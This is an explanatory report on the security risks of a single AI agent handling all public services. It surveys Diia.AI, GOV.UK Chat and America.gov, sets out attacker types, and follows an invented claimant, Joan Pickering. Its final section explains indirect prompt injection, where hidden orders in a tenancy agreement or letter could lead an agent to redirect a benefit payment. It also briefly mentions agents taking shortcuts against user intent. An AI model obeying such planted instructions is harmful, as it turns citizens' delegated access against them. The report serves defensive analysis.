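# Security failure modes of a single AI agent trusted across all public services

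## What a single agent for public services does and who might attack it

A citizen-government agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that deals with public bodies on a person's behalf, such as by submitting applications, making payments, reporting changes and replying to letters. A universal agent is one that can do this at every public service through one account. As of December 2026, no government runs a universal agent, but several have built parts of one, and a few have set dates for more.

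A person who moves house usually has to tell the tax office, the vehicle registry, the electoral register and a doctor's surgery separately, each through its own form. With a universal agent, the person would describe the move in one ordinary sentence, and the agent would notify each office. To do this, it has to read the person's letters, act on their behalf and access their records at many agencies. Anyone who deceived the agent, stole the login or tampered with the underlying software could use the same powers, and a fault in the agent could affect every service at once.

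### Chatbots, government agents and private agents

Officials, vendors and journalists use "AI agent" for systems with very different powers. A chatbot gives information, so a wrong answer misleads the reader but changes no record unless the reader acts on it. An agent run by a government takes actions such as issuing a document, altering a record or filing a claim, and the government chooses the model, sets the permissions and is responsible for the results. A citizen's own commercial agent, such as a ChatGPT session asked to complete a benefits form, also takes actions, but the government neither bought nor tested it.

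Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, describe this last difference as between agents deployed "by" government and agents deployed "onto" it. A government that buys its own agent can write security requirements into the contract and test the product before launch. They argue that it cannot choose a private agent's model, see the model's instructions, or tell whether the citizen intended what the agent submitted. They see a possible middle ground in which citizens use their own tools but log in through a government identity, and governments admit only certified outside agents through controlled gateways. For now, most services are closed to private agents. Parazzoli and Monge cite RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, in all of which AI systems can describe public services far better than agents can reach them.

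Parazzoli and Monge treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its ownership. Autonomy covers who starts a task and how far the agent goes before it checks with a person. They also distinguish agents that know one field deeply from those that coordinate across many, as a universal agent does by definition. Its designers still have to decide how often it would check with a person.

Careless naming also makes evidence less reliable. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types, from hand-coded rules to agentic systems, and checks recent highly cited research against them. Of the papers checked, 31% motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the studied system supports. It is easy to make the same mistake in security, for example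 by treating a chatbot's clean record as evidence of how an agent with the power to redirect a pension would behave.

### What governments have built so far

Ukraine's Diia.AI comes closest to the definition of a citizen-government agent. Diia is the country's public-services portal and mobile app, and the assistant appeared on the portal in autumn 2025. Its first service was issuing income certificates. According to the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), a user types a request and receives the certificate in their personal account, with an email when it is ready. On 14 May 2026 the government added the assistant to the app. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, lists three functions there: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines. The ministry advertises paying fines in the chat, but it describes the assistant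 as sending a notice of the fine and a payment link, which suggests that the citizen still makes the payment.

Moving the assistant from the Diia portal to the phone app greatly enlarged its audience. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of its AI centre, said the portal had 6 million users a year and the app more than 22 million. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 3 million users of the mobile agent in the month after launch. The assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model, was still in open beta when it reached the app. The OECD describes a split design that keeps data from state registries away from the cloud and passes every query through a filter for harmful or suspicious content.

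None of the four functions, as the ministry and the OECD describe them, changes a government record. An impostor who gained access could learn somebody's income or address, but could not use the assistant to redirect that person's benefits to another bank account.

The British government has a chatbot and a plan for agents. The chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions from about 80,000 pages of official guidance inside the government's mobile app. The Government Digital Service opened it quietly on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). It warns users not to share personal information and filters out any they do share. Security experts, including the state's AI Security Institute, tested it before release. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports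 that it moved during development from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude. Users sign in to the app with GOV.UK One Login, the government's common account, which also gives access to other services, but the chatbot does not yet use that login to act on their behalf.

The British plan goes much further. Government Transformation's *Agentic AI trial to support citizens with life admin*, published while Peter Kyle was technology secretary, describes a tender to AI laboratories, a pilot of six to twelve months starting with jobs and skills, and national scaling from late 2027 if the prototypes prove reliable. One possible later use is a small-scale universal agent for people moving home, which would change the address on their driving licence, doctor's registration and the electoral roll in one go. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young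 people into work* (2026) announced a separate, more cautious project for young jobseekers in Liverpool on 20 November. Work starts in January 2027, and trained professionals will make every decision about a young person's support.

The United States launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The site answers questions from official sources and needs no account. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it uses the Grok and Gemini models. It can guide a person through an application but cannot file one. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users can also upload PDFs that agencies send them and ask what they mean, which matters for security. America.gov therefore already does the reading that a universal agent would do, but it does not yet act for users. The site promises to offer forms, applications and renewals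 in one place by early 2027, including Medicare enrolment and passport applications.

An executive order signed the day America.gov launched requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles (2026) in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a newsletter article that goes through Executive Order 14432 by section, reports that the order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, apart from tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order makes Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, the way into America.gov. It also includes a promise not to create a central federal system of records about the American people. These provisions are compatible because records can stay with each agency while one credential gives access to all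 of them. The White House budget office has 90 days from the signing, until late December 2026, to issue its implementation memo.

In late October, former government technology officials proposed going beyond the portal to change the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state benefits (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*). An agent connected to those systems would be much closer to the decisions about who gets money.

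Estonia's government published its vision for Bürokratt, a virtual assistant for all public services, in February 2020, but progress has been slow. According to Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's site on shared digital services, Bürokratt is meant to cover about 3,000 state e-services in a single conversation but is currently a set of linked chatbots on public authorities' websites. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, updated November 2026) reports that 22 public-sector service environments used it as of March 2026. The Information System Authority's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a tool that finds information and passes people to a human when it gets stuck. The authority, which develops Bürokratt, also leads a project called Aruait to prepare the rules and technology for autonomous assistants in the public sector.

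In June 2026 the Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved a proposal to give AI agents their own official digital identities. *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) quotes him explaining that "it must be clear who is acting on whose behalf with what rights". Public services would at least be able to identify a private agent that had such an identity.

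The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious timetable. On 23 April 2026 its government set a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Ministers and directors general will be assessed on how fast they adopt it. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses and a plan to train 80,000 employees, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The cabinet left the targets and indicators to teams inside each ministry. Because the two-year target counts internal operations as well as services, meeting it would not by itself give residents a universal agent. But the target would put pressure on officials to connect systems quickly,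 and the person who decides whether a connection is safe enough may also be appraised on speed.

### How a language model comes to change a record

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to come next. It cannot open a database on its own, so developers surround it with ordinary software that lets it act.

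A tool call is a request by which an AI model makes other software do something, such as change a record or send a payment. Before the conversation starts, the surrounding software gives the model a written list of tools, each with a name, a short description and blanks to fill in. A tool for changing an address might need a person's identity number, the new address and a starting date. The developers have also trained the model on many examples in which the right response to a request was a correctly completed tool call rather than conversation. When somebody writes that they have moved, the model is therefore likely to produce the name of the address tool with the person's details in the blanks.

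The surrounding software recognises the format and passes the request to the agency's computer. It then adds the computer's answer ("address changed", or "no such person") to the model's input, and the model writes another tool call or a reply to the citizen. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it.

The model only writes requests. The surrounding software carries them out using keys the government has given it, so those keys and the agency's own checks limit what the agent can do. The government's rules, the citizen's message, an uploaded letter and an agency's answer all reach the model as text. Developers label these parts and train the model to treat them differently, but the training is imperfect, and the model can sometimes follow a sentence in a letter as if it were an order.

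### Who would attack it

Five kinds of people or organisations could interfere with a universal agent. They differ in their initial access to it as much as in their goals.

| Attacker | Starting point | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criminal | No lawful access; works with stolen passwords, false messages or doctored files | Money; personal data to sell or to use in another fraud |
| Dishonest claimant | A genuine account, or one in an invented name | Money, by way of a record showing a job loss, address or household that is false |
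| Insider | A job at an agency or at the contractor that runs the agent | Data to sell; a changed record as a favour or for a bribe; now and then disruption, out of a grievance |
| Hostile state | Skilled staff, patience and no need to make a profit | Data on particular people; disruption; changed records that damage trust in government |
| Supplier | Builds or hosts the model, the login or the software around it | Data, or a commercial hold over the government that is hard to break |

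In practice, an attack can involve more than one row of the table. A gang can bribe a clerk, and a foreign intelligence service can break into a well-meaning supplier. Suppliers can also accidentally do harm by releasing an update that nobody tested properly.

### One citizen's case, from login to payment

Joan Pickering, 47, is an invented citizen of an invented country that has finished building a universal agent. In the same week, she moved to a flat in another town and lost her job as a stock clerk. On a Monday evening she opens the government app and types that she has a new address and is out of work.

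Before any of that, she has to log in. When she first opened the account, the government checked her passport and a photograph of her face. This was identity proofing, which checks that a new applicant is the real person they say they are. Tonight the app only has to check that she is the person who opened the account, which is authentication. A dishonest claimant would attack the proofing, to open an account for somebody who does not exist or who knows nothing about it. An outside criminal would rather attack the authentication, because a working account already has a history and a bank account attached. A successful attack on authentication is called account takeover, which means gaining control of another person's account or of an account linked to their records. Some intruders might want an address rather than money, such as a violent former partner looking for her new home or a hostile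 state looking for an exile.

The agent asks for proof, so Joan photographs her tenancy agreement and uploads a letter from her old employer that gives her last day and her final pay. Software turns both into text. A dishonest claimant would forge the employer's letter here, and AI tools that write convincing letters let one person do it hundreds of times. Joan is honest, but she did not write either document. The tenancy agreement came by email from a letting agency, and a criminal who had broken into the agency's mail could have added a line meant for the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection: an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. The criminal would want the agent to change a record, most profitably the number of the bank account that receives Joan's benefit.

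Joan's message and the text of her papers now go to the model. The supplier matters most at this step. Diia.AI, GOV.UK Chat and America.gov all depend on models from private American companies, and Joan's government has bought one too. An employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its systems, might read her conversation if the contract and the design allow it to leave government machines. Someone able to alter the model could do more, and a hostile state has the patience to try. Trouble can also arise without malice. If a new version of the model misreads a common type of employer's letter, it misreads it for everyone who lost a job that week. This is a correlated failure, in which many services or cases fail together because they share a cause.

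The model then produces six tool calls. Four change Joan's address at the vehicle registry, the electoral register, the health service and the tax office. The fifth opens a claim for unemployment benefit, and the sixth confirms the bank account for payment. The software around the model holds keys to all six systems. Under the rule of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access needed for the current task, it would hold only those six permissions, and only for as long as Joan's case needs them. A universal agent is in tension with that rule because its appeal is that it can access any service. An insider at the contractor could widen the permissions, add an unapproved tool or read the logs, which now contain Joan's address, earnings and health registration together. An outsider who hid an instruction in the tenancy agreement would also succeed at this step if the model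 made a seventh call that Joan never asked for.

Each agency's database receives its request and accepts or rejects it. For the benefit claim, a program of the type Rystrøm and colleagues call hand-coded uses Joan's earnings and dates to work out what she is due. If one of those figures is false, the program will still calculate from it. A clerk at the agency could look up her address for a friend or approve a claim for a cousin, as clerks could before the agent existed. A hostile state could copy the same databases in bulk, shut them down, or strike enough people off the electoral register to cast doubt on a vote.

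Such departments are already targets. On 26 November 2026 somebody attacked the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department called it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" and took online services down as a precaution (CBS News, *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline*, 2026). Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He did not explain how, and the government named no suspect (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). Canada's government made a similar statement about its own networks the same day, also without technical evidence (KBY Technologies, *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, 2026). Nobody has suggested that the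 British attackers went through a citizen-facing agent. The case shows that a government may not know, or may not say, which row of the table its attacker belongs in.

The last step in Joan's case is the payment. A criminal who has changed the bank details needs the money to stay in the wrong account only for the hours it takes to move it on. A dishonest claimant wants the payments to continue after starting a new job. An attacker who wants to cause disruption tries to stop them, and one missed payment could leave Joan, who has a new landlord and no wages, without money for rent. When British benefit websites went down in November, people already receiving benefits and pensions were still paid as normal, as the Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) had promised. New claimants like Joan had a harder week. KBY Technologies reports that the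 department moved 1,400 staff to answering telephones and offered to backdate claims that people could not make online. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online on 2 December, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* (2026), but the online services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, stayed offline.

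## Three views on whether public services should share one agent

After the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, one official might decide that the government cannot defend hundreds of separate systems and should have its best staff protect one universal agent instead. Another might be relieved that the department's websites were not also the point of access to every other service.

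People who write about AI in government disagree about whether public services should share one agent. Some want one official agent with strong central defences. Others would accept a shared agent as long as it cannot approve anything important by itself. A third view is that services should not share an agent at all, because the real danger is access to everything through one channel.

Few of these writers have addressed exactly this question. Advocates of government agents write mostly about convenience, cybersecurity agencies write about AI agents in all kinds of organisations, and the best-known argument against uniform software dates from 2003 and concerns Microsoft Windows. Applying their arguments to a universal agent often means drawing conclusions that they did not draw.

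### One official agent with central defences

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for a government organised around AI agents. Luukas Ilves, the lead author, is a former chief information officer of Estonia who has advised Ukraine's government, and Manuel Kilian directs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin. They want to replace separate portals with "one multimodal shell", a single interface that people could use by chat, voice or web. Behind it, a layer of software would combine services from many agencies. Someone whose house was damaged by a storm would ask for help, and the agent would file the insurance claim, apply for relief funds and schedule inspections. In GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*, Kilian gives the birth of a child as another example. An agent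 that knew the family's circumstances could start the necessary services without waiting for the parents to find each form.

A later version of the plan appeared at a summit in Tallinn in October 2025. In it, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, wrote that his country was moving towards a model in which only "one request or a single voice message" separates a need from its result. Defense One's *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI* (2025) reports his words. It also notes that a Russian cyberattack took essential services in Estonia offline in 2007, and that the country has been modernising its digital government aggressively ever since. This history makes it hard to dismiss these advocates as naive about attackers.

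The plan's main attraction is convenience, but it includes several security measures. A delegation token, a digital credential that the citizen could revoke, would record who may act for whom, on which tasks and for how long. A registry would list every authorised agent and the limits of its powers, and would include a switch to turn each agent off. Ilves and colleagues expect that combining live activity logs from across government and critical infrastructure would reveal coordinated attacks sooner, and that full logs of every decision would leave officials less room for corruption.

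The argument for combined logs also applies to fraud. If forty benefit claims at forty local offices all name the same bank account, each office sees one ordinary claim, but a team that can see all forty notices the pattern immediately. That team could also find a malicious sentence in one uploaded letter and block it everywhere the same afternoon.

Another general argument favors putting scarce experts in one place. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that one operating system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He was discussing corporate computer departments, so extending his argument to government is an inference, but a reasonable one given what is known about government computing. Ilves and colleagues describe agencies that still run software on fixed machines, some of them 1990s servers,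 and say most governments are a decade away from good commercial practice.

Officials' own accounts also make the skills shortage plausible. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials at six agencies, who said that digital skills were generally weak outside specialist units and that workloads were heavy. Six people from a course that one of the researchers coordinated cannot represent German government. But if their experience is common, many agencies would be unable to secure their own agents.

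However, central experts would defend only the agent, while the agencies' old databases stayed behind it and the old portals stayed beside it. As long as those portals remain open, the agent is an additional entrance to defend. A government gets the full benefit of one well-defended entrance only if it closes the others, which would shut out people who cannot or will not use an AI agent.

Supporters also argue that citizens will use agents whether or not governments supply them. In an Australian survey, 21% of people said they use generative AI to find information about government services, as did 29% of daily AI users, according to *RADAR* (2026), the benchmark that Parazzoli and Monge cite. Looking up information is fairly harmless, but someone who wants a commercial agent to complete a form behind a login has to give it their password or a browser where they are already signed in. Friends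 of Europe's *The agentic state*, an article based on a conversation with Ilves, warns that if governments do not set boundaries for agents, outside platforms with different incentives may do so instead.

This is a good argument for official rules but a weaker one for an official universal agent, since launching one would not stop people from using the others. Ilves told an audience in Tallinn that citizens might talk to a government agent or use the one on their own phone. A government that allows both has to defend against attacks on either kind of agent.

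Companies that sell such systems make the strongest claims about logging. In *The new era of public sector service* (2026), Kendall Collins, who runs the government cloud business of the software company Salesforce, promises "a perfect audit log of every rule followed and every action taken". A good log would help investigators reconstruct what happened to Joan Pickering's benefit payment. It would not necessarily stop the payment, because a tool call caused by an attacker's hidden sentence can look exactly like one that Joan wanted. Collins also cites Estonia's Bürokratt as an example of agents that can renew a passport across agencies, although the system in use today is a set of linked chatbots.

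The advocates know about these attacks. The October version of *The Agentic State* discusses malicious prompts, impersonation of agents, and agents that gain extra rights through one another, according to ComplexDiscovery's AI-assisted summary, also titled *The Agentic State*. The October version also proposes continuous monitoring and quarantine for compromised systems. The May version explicitly leaves AI safety and supply-chain problems for later work. The case for central defences depends heavily on a central team being able to stop a deceived agent before it does harm, and neither monitoring nor a registry shows that a team could do this.

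### One interface with divided powers

A government could keep the single conversation and still deny the agent the power to finish anything important by separating reading information, performing actions, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the Estonian Information System Authority's description of the country's project on rules for AI agents, makes this separation. The authority writes that "permission to retrieve information should not automatically imply permission to perform an action", and that permission to carry out a task does not determine who must sign for it.

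In Joan's case, the agent could read her tenancy agreement and fill in the forms, but the benefits agency would ask her separately to confirm a new bank account, and the agent could not answer for her. Accountants have long applied the same rule to people. The clerk who prepares a payment does not also authorise it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice.

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, supports a version of this with finer limits. Under the plan for official agent identities, a person could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting within a set monetary limit, according to *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. The plan is partly meant to spare people from giving an assistant access to all their rights, services and data. It addresses the worry about passwords and commercial agents without requiring the government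 to run a universal agent.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the most authoritative support for limiting agents. Six cybersecurity agencies in five countries published this joint advice on 1 May 2026: CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency; the National Security Agency; and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA's announcement (2026) highlights three risks: agents that gain more access than anyone meant to give them, behaviour that nobody designed, and uncertainty about who is responsible.

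Its central recommendation is that organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary (2026), they should start with low-risk tasks, extend the agent's use gradually, strictly limit its privileges and keep people overseeing it. The agencies were addressing governments, infrastructure operators and companies in general, and a citizen-facing agent is one of many applications their advice covers.

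Read literally, the advice goes further than dividing an agent's powers. Benefit claims, tax records and health registrations are sensitive and not low-risk, so a government that followed the advice exactly would not connect an agent to them yet, even to read them. Because the advice recommends expanding gradually, it could still allow such connections later. Different parts of one state can favour different approaches. Britain's cybersecurity centre helped write this advice after another part of the government had raised the idea of an agent for people moving home.

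The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August 2026, telling them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or the authority to make decisions. It warned that agents can find shortcuts that technically meet a goal but conflict with what the user intended, so limits matter even when nobody is attacking. Australians who followed this advice would have to refuse a universal agent with full powers if their government offered one.

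Dividing powers means rebuilding the systems that decide who may do what. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide from an American working group on identity management, points out that federal access controls assume human users who log in, click at human speed and hold fairly fixed permissions. An agent works much faster and can start other agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, similarly argue in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) that security measures have to cover an agent's ability to plan and act, since attackers already exploit that autonomy.

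People who favour a more powerful agent object that constant confirmation would destroy its benefits. Ilves and colleagues ask when human review becomes "a costly reflex" that adds no real protection. Constant confirmation also raises a serious security concern. A person who confirms twenty harmless changes a month may confirm a fraudulent twenty-first without reading it, and would then share the blame for a fraud the system was supposed to prevent.

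Another objection is that separate authorisation protects money and records much better than it protects secrets, because reading a secret can do harm without any further action. Joan could refuse to confirm a new bank account, but a confirmation step would not help her once a violent former partner had used the agent to find her address.

Pace is also an issue. Estonia's project has a budget of €1 million and plans to test one service process from start to finish by April 2028. By then the United Arab Emirates intends to have met its far larger target for agentic AI. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of government officials wrote in September 2026 that agents' capabilities were growing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe. The officials were giving their own views, not the OECD's, but the gap they describe explains why a government might launch the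 shared interface first and leave the divided powers for later.

### Separate services without a shared agent

The main legal argument against joining services comes from data-protection law. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a body that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes this binding, except where the person consents or a law permits the new use. The Estonian authority lists purpose limitation among the safeguards for its own project, so supporters of divided powers also accept the principle. They disagree with opponents of sharing about whether one agent can comply with it.

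The principle has a security benefit because when each office holds only what it needs, a thief who breaks into one office, or a clerk who misuses a login there, learns about only part of a person's life. Joan uploaded her tenancy agreement to prove her address, but it also shows her rent, her landlord and perhaps the name of somebody who lives with her. All of this would interest a benefits investigator, a debt collector or a stalker. A universal agent would process that document in the same conversation as her earnings and her health registration. Even if every agency kept its own database, the agent's records could combine the information.

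Much of the objection doesn't apply when Joan herself asks the agent to combine her information. She has always been free to carry her papers from one office to another, and an agent that does this at her request serves her purpose, not the government's. But the objection still applies when somebody else has her login or a hidden instruction has replaced her request, because the agent would then combine the same information just as efficiently for the attacker.

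The objection is stronger against the more ambitious proposals. Ilves and colleagues imagine public agents that maintain "administrative models of eligibility, preference, and risk" for individual citizens, so that people don't have to search for services. These models would be updated with the citizen's consent. Ilves and colleagues would also attach privacy rules to individual fields and rows of data and check each query against them. Such rules could restrain an honest but curious agency, but they would be less effective against someone who controlled the agent, because the requests would arrive with Joan's authority and a plausible purpose. A legislature could also authorise new uses of the profile long after citizens had agreed to the original ones.

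In the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, data-protection officers are already responsible for policing these boundaries. They can veto a project, and EU law requires them to be independent. Some project staff admitted to cutting back their plans before consulting them. These officers usually approve a project when it begins or changes, but an agent that works across departments needs constant supervision. Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination and do not conclude that governments should avoid shared agents. But they suggest that agents for narrow fields may be more practical, because the weaknesses of current systems grow as their scope widens. Following that suggestion would mean a separate agent for each service.

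Some non-lawyers also distrust joined government access. In TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, the reviewer found the site useful but was "not sure I trust where this is going". The American executive order's promise not to centralise records suggests that its drafters expected this reaction.

#### The danger of uniform software

A second argument against sharing concerns breakdown more than surveillance. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk, because if almost everyone runs the same software, one flaw exposes almost everyone. Security specialists call such uniformity a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop.

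Geer explained the reasoning in *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine exchange with a critic, Dave Aucsmith. He distinguished an attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites, from a cascade, in which each captured computer attacks the next. He thought owners willing to pay for layered defences and spare copies could protect a unique asset. Cascades worried him more, because they spread most easily when every machine has the same security flaws, and he believed only a diversity of platforms could stop them.

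This only partly supports each side of the present debate. A universal agent would be unique and essential, so supporters of central defences could quote Geer's advice to spend heavily on protecting such a system. But spare copies help much less against deception than against a broken machine or a severed cable, because ten copies of one language model are likely to misread the same forged letter in the same way.

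Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. Organisations standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their systems. An airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to protect itself against a design fault that grounds one type. A government that diversified would have to pay for dozens of agents, each with its own contract, tests and security team.

Schneier helped write the 2003 report, but by 2010 he saw three flaws in its argument. First, computers with the same software still differ in their settings, updates and surrounding defences. The Storm worm, for example, a malicious program that spread between computers, hit at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, he agreed with Aucsmith that diversity takes money and expertise. Third, a choice of two or three products gives very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato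 varieties that protected South American farmers from blight. He argued that a mixed network may even be less secure, because an attacker can choose its weakest part.

These replies were about office computers, and some apply to a universal agent better than others. The point about settings helps the agent's supporters least, because computers vary when many people look after them, whereas millions of citizens would use one agent with one configuration. Any useful variation would have to come from the separate checks agencies make before accepting its requests. The argument about the weakest part also assumes that breaking into one part gives access to the rest. If agencies share neither an agent nor a login, a criminal who deceives the worst of their agents may get no further than that agency.

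The argument about limited choice is much harder for opponents of sharing to answer. Ukraine's Diia.AI and America.gov both use Google's Gemini, although the governments built them separately. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) warns in a policy brief that a handful of private firms control the designs on which today's agents depend. If forty agencies each bought their own agent, most of those agents might still run on the same two or three models and share their weaknesses. According to Slashdot, by 2014 Geer was less worried about Windows than about shared components such as OpenSSL, the encryption software in which programmers had found the Heartbleed flaw.

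Keeping agents separate would not remove the risk that their reactions to one failure cause others. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) opens with an imagined disaster in July 2028. A small bug takes down a major internet provider, many companies' agents automatically start up servers at its rivals, and their reaction spreads the failure.

Later events partly supported both sides of the 2003 dispute. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble parts of the code in Windows Vista, so that attackers could not rely on every copy being alike. Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Securosis' *Ranum’s Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) agrees with Marcus Ranum, another critic of the report, and points out that much of the original argument rested on Microsoft's poor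 security at the time, which the company had since begun to take seriously. Good management and variety within a single product can therefore both make uniform software safer. It is much less certain that a government could do either with a language model it rents from a company.

### Where the views part

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who believes that no government should be able to see a person's whole life at once will object even to an agent that nobody can attack. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on five factual questions.

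- **Can an agent resist instructions hidden in what it reads?** If it could reliably tell Joan's wishes from a sentence in her letting agency's email, central defences would look much stronger. Supporters of divided powers assume that some of these attacks will succeed and plan for that.

- **When an attacker does deceive the agent, can other systems contain the damage?** The case for a shared interface with divided powers depends almost entirely on this. Evidence that separate checks stop false payments would support it, but would not settle what happens to information that the agent has already revealed.

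- **Does one account raise the stakes of impersonation?** A government can afford better protection for a single login than for forty. A thief who gets past that protection also gains forty services' worth of access, so takeovers would have to become much rarer for citizens to be safer overall.

- **Does an agent help fraudsters more than investigators?** The people who want central defences expect investigators to gain from seeing every claim together. A fraudster may gain more from a patient assistant that knows every form and never tires of submitting them, especially if agencies pay first and compare records later.

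- **Does sharing turn rare failures into national ones?** Separate services break down too, and perhaps more often, but usually on different days. When Britain's benefits websites failed in November, the department could move staff to the telephones. If every public service lost its main channel on the same morning, every department would need a reserve like that at once.

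## How a document or letter can give the agent orders

Joan Pickering's agent has to read what other people write, including her old employer's letter, her tenancy agreement and the tax office's records. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts orders in such material. This attack exploits the way language models take in text, so it threatens every agent built on one, whoever runs it.

### One stream of text

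A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every token can affect what the model writes next, including those from a stranger's letter.

Developers train the model to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of research on these attacks, summarises the ranking in AI companies' documents. The model provider's rules have the most authority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's messages. Uploaded files, web pages, answers from other software and automatically saved memories have no authority.

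In ordinary software, a programmer could enforce that ranking with a fixed rule. A model only learns it as a tendency, which can fail when a text is unlike the training examples. Nobody can test every possible text either. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different sequences of 50 tokens.

Even with a perfect ranking, the agent would still have to work out what the user wants. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is just part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to do what the document requires.

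Official letters are full of instructions. A tax demand gives an amount, a deadline and an account to pay into, and a benefits agency may ask for two more payslips. Joan often wants her agent to follow these instructions exactly. An agent that ignored every instruction in her post would resist many attacks, but it would be of little use in dealing with these letters.

### Why the fix for databases does not work here

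Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, for which programmers found a reliable fix. Programs give databases commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a benefits website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may get the database to run it, and could read or alter every record.

The fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the contents of the gap separately. Because the command is already set, the database treats the contents as a plain value, even if they look like another command.

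David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that language models have no separate category for instructions. Inside a model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to prioritize genuine instructions, mark outside material more clearly, or scan for attacks. He expects these measures to make attacks harder, but thinks developers may never be able to prevent them all. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the order.

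David C prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with special authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. For example, a program on a shared computer has permission to write to the company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the program to save some results under the billing file's name, and the program overwrites the bills. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the user's own permissions before it saves anything.

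A language model is harder to fix because it has to work out from the text whose wishes it is carrying out. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable". Joan's agent has keys to six government systems. If a criminal writes to her and the model follows an instruction in the message, the criminal gains the use of those keys. David C advises designers to assume they have given the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For a universal agent, that would mean access to every public service Joan can use.

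He also concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He was not writing specifically about public-service agents, but a government would have to decide whether it could tolerate that risk before letting an agent redirect payments. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI has publicly shared his view of the flaw since late 2025, and that researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable".

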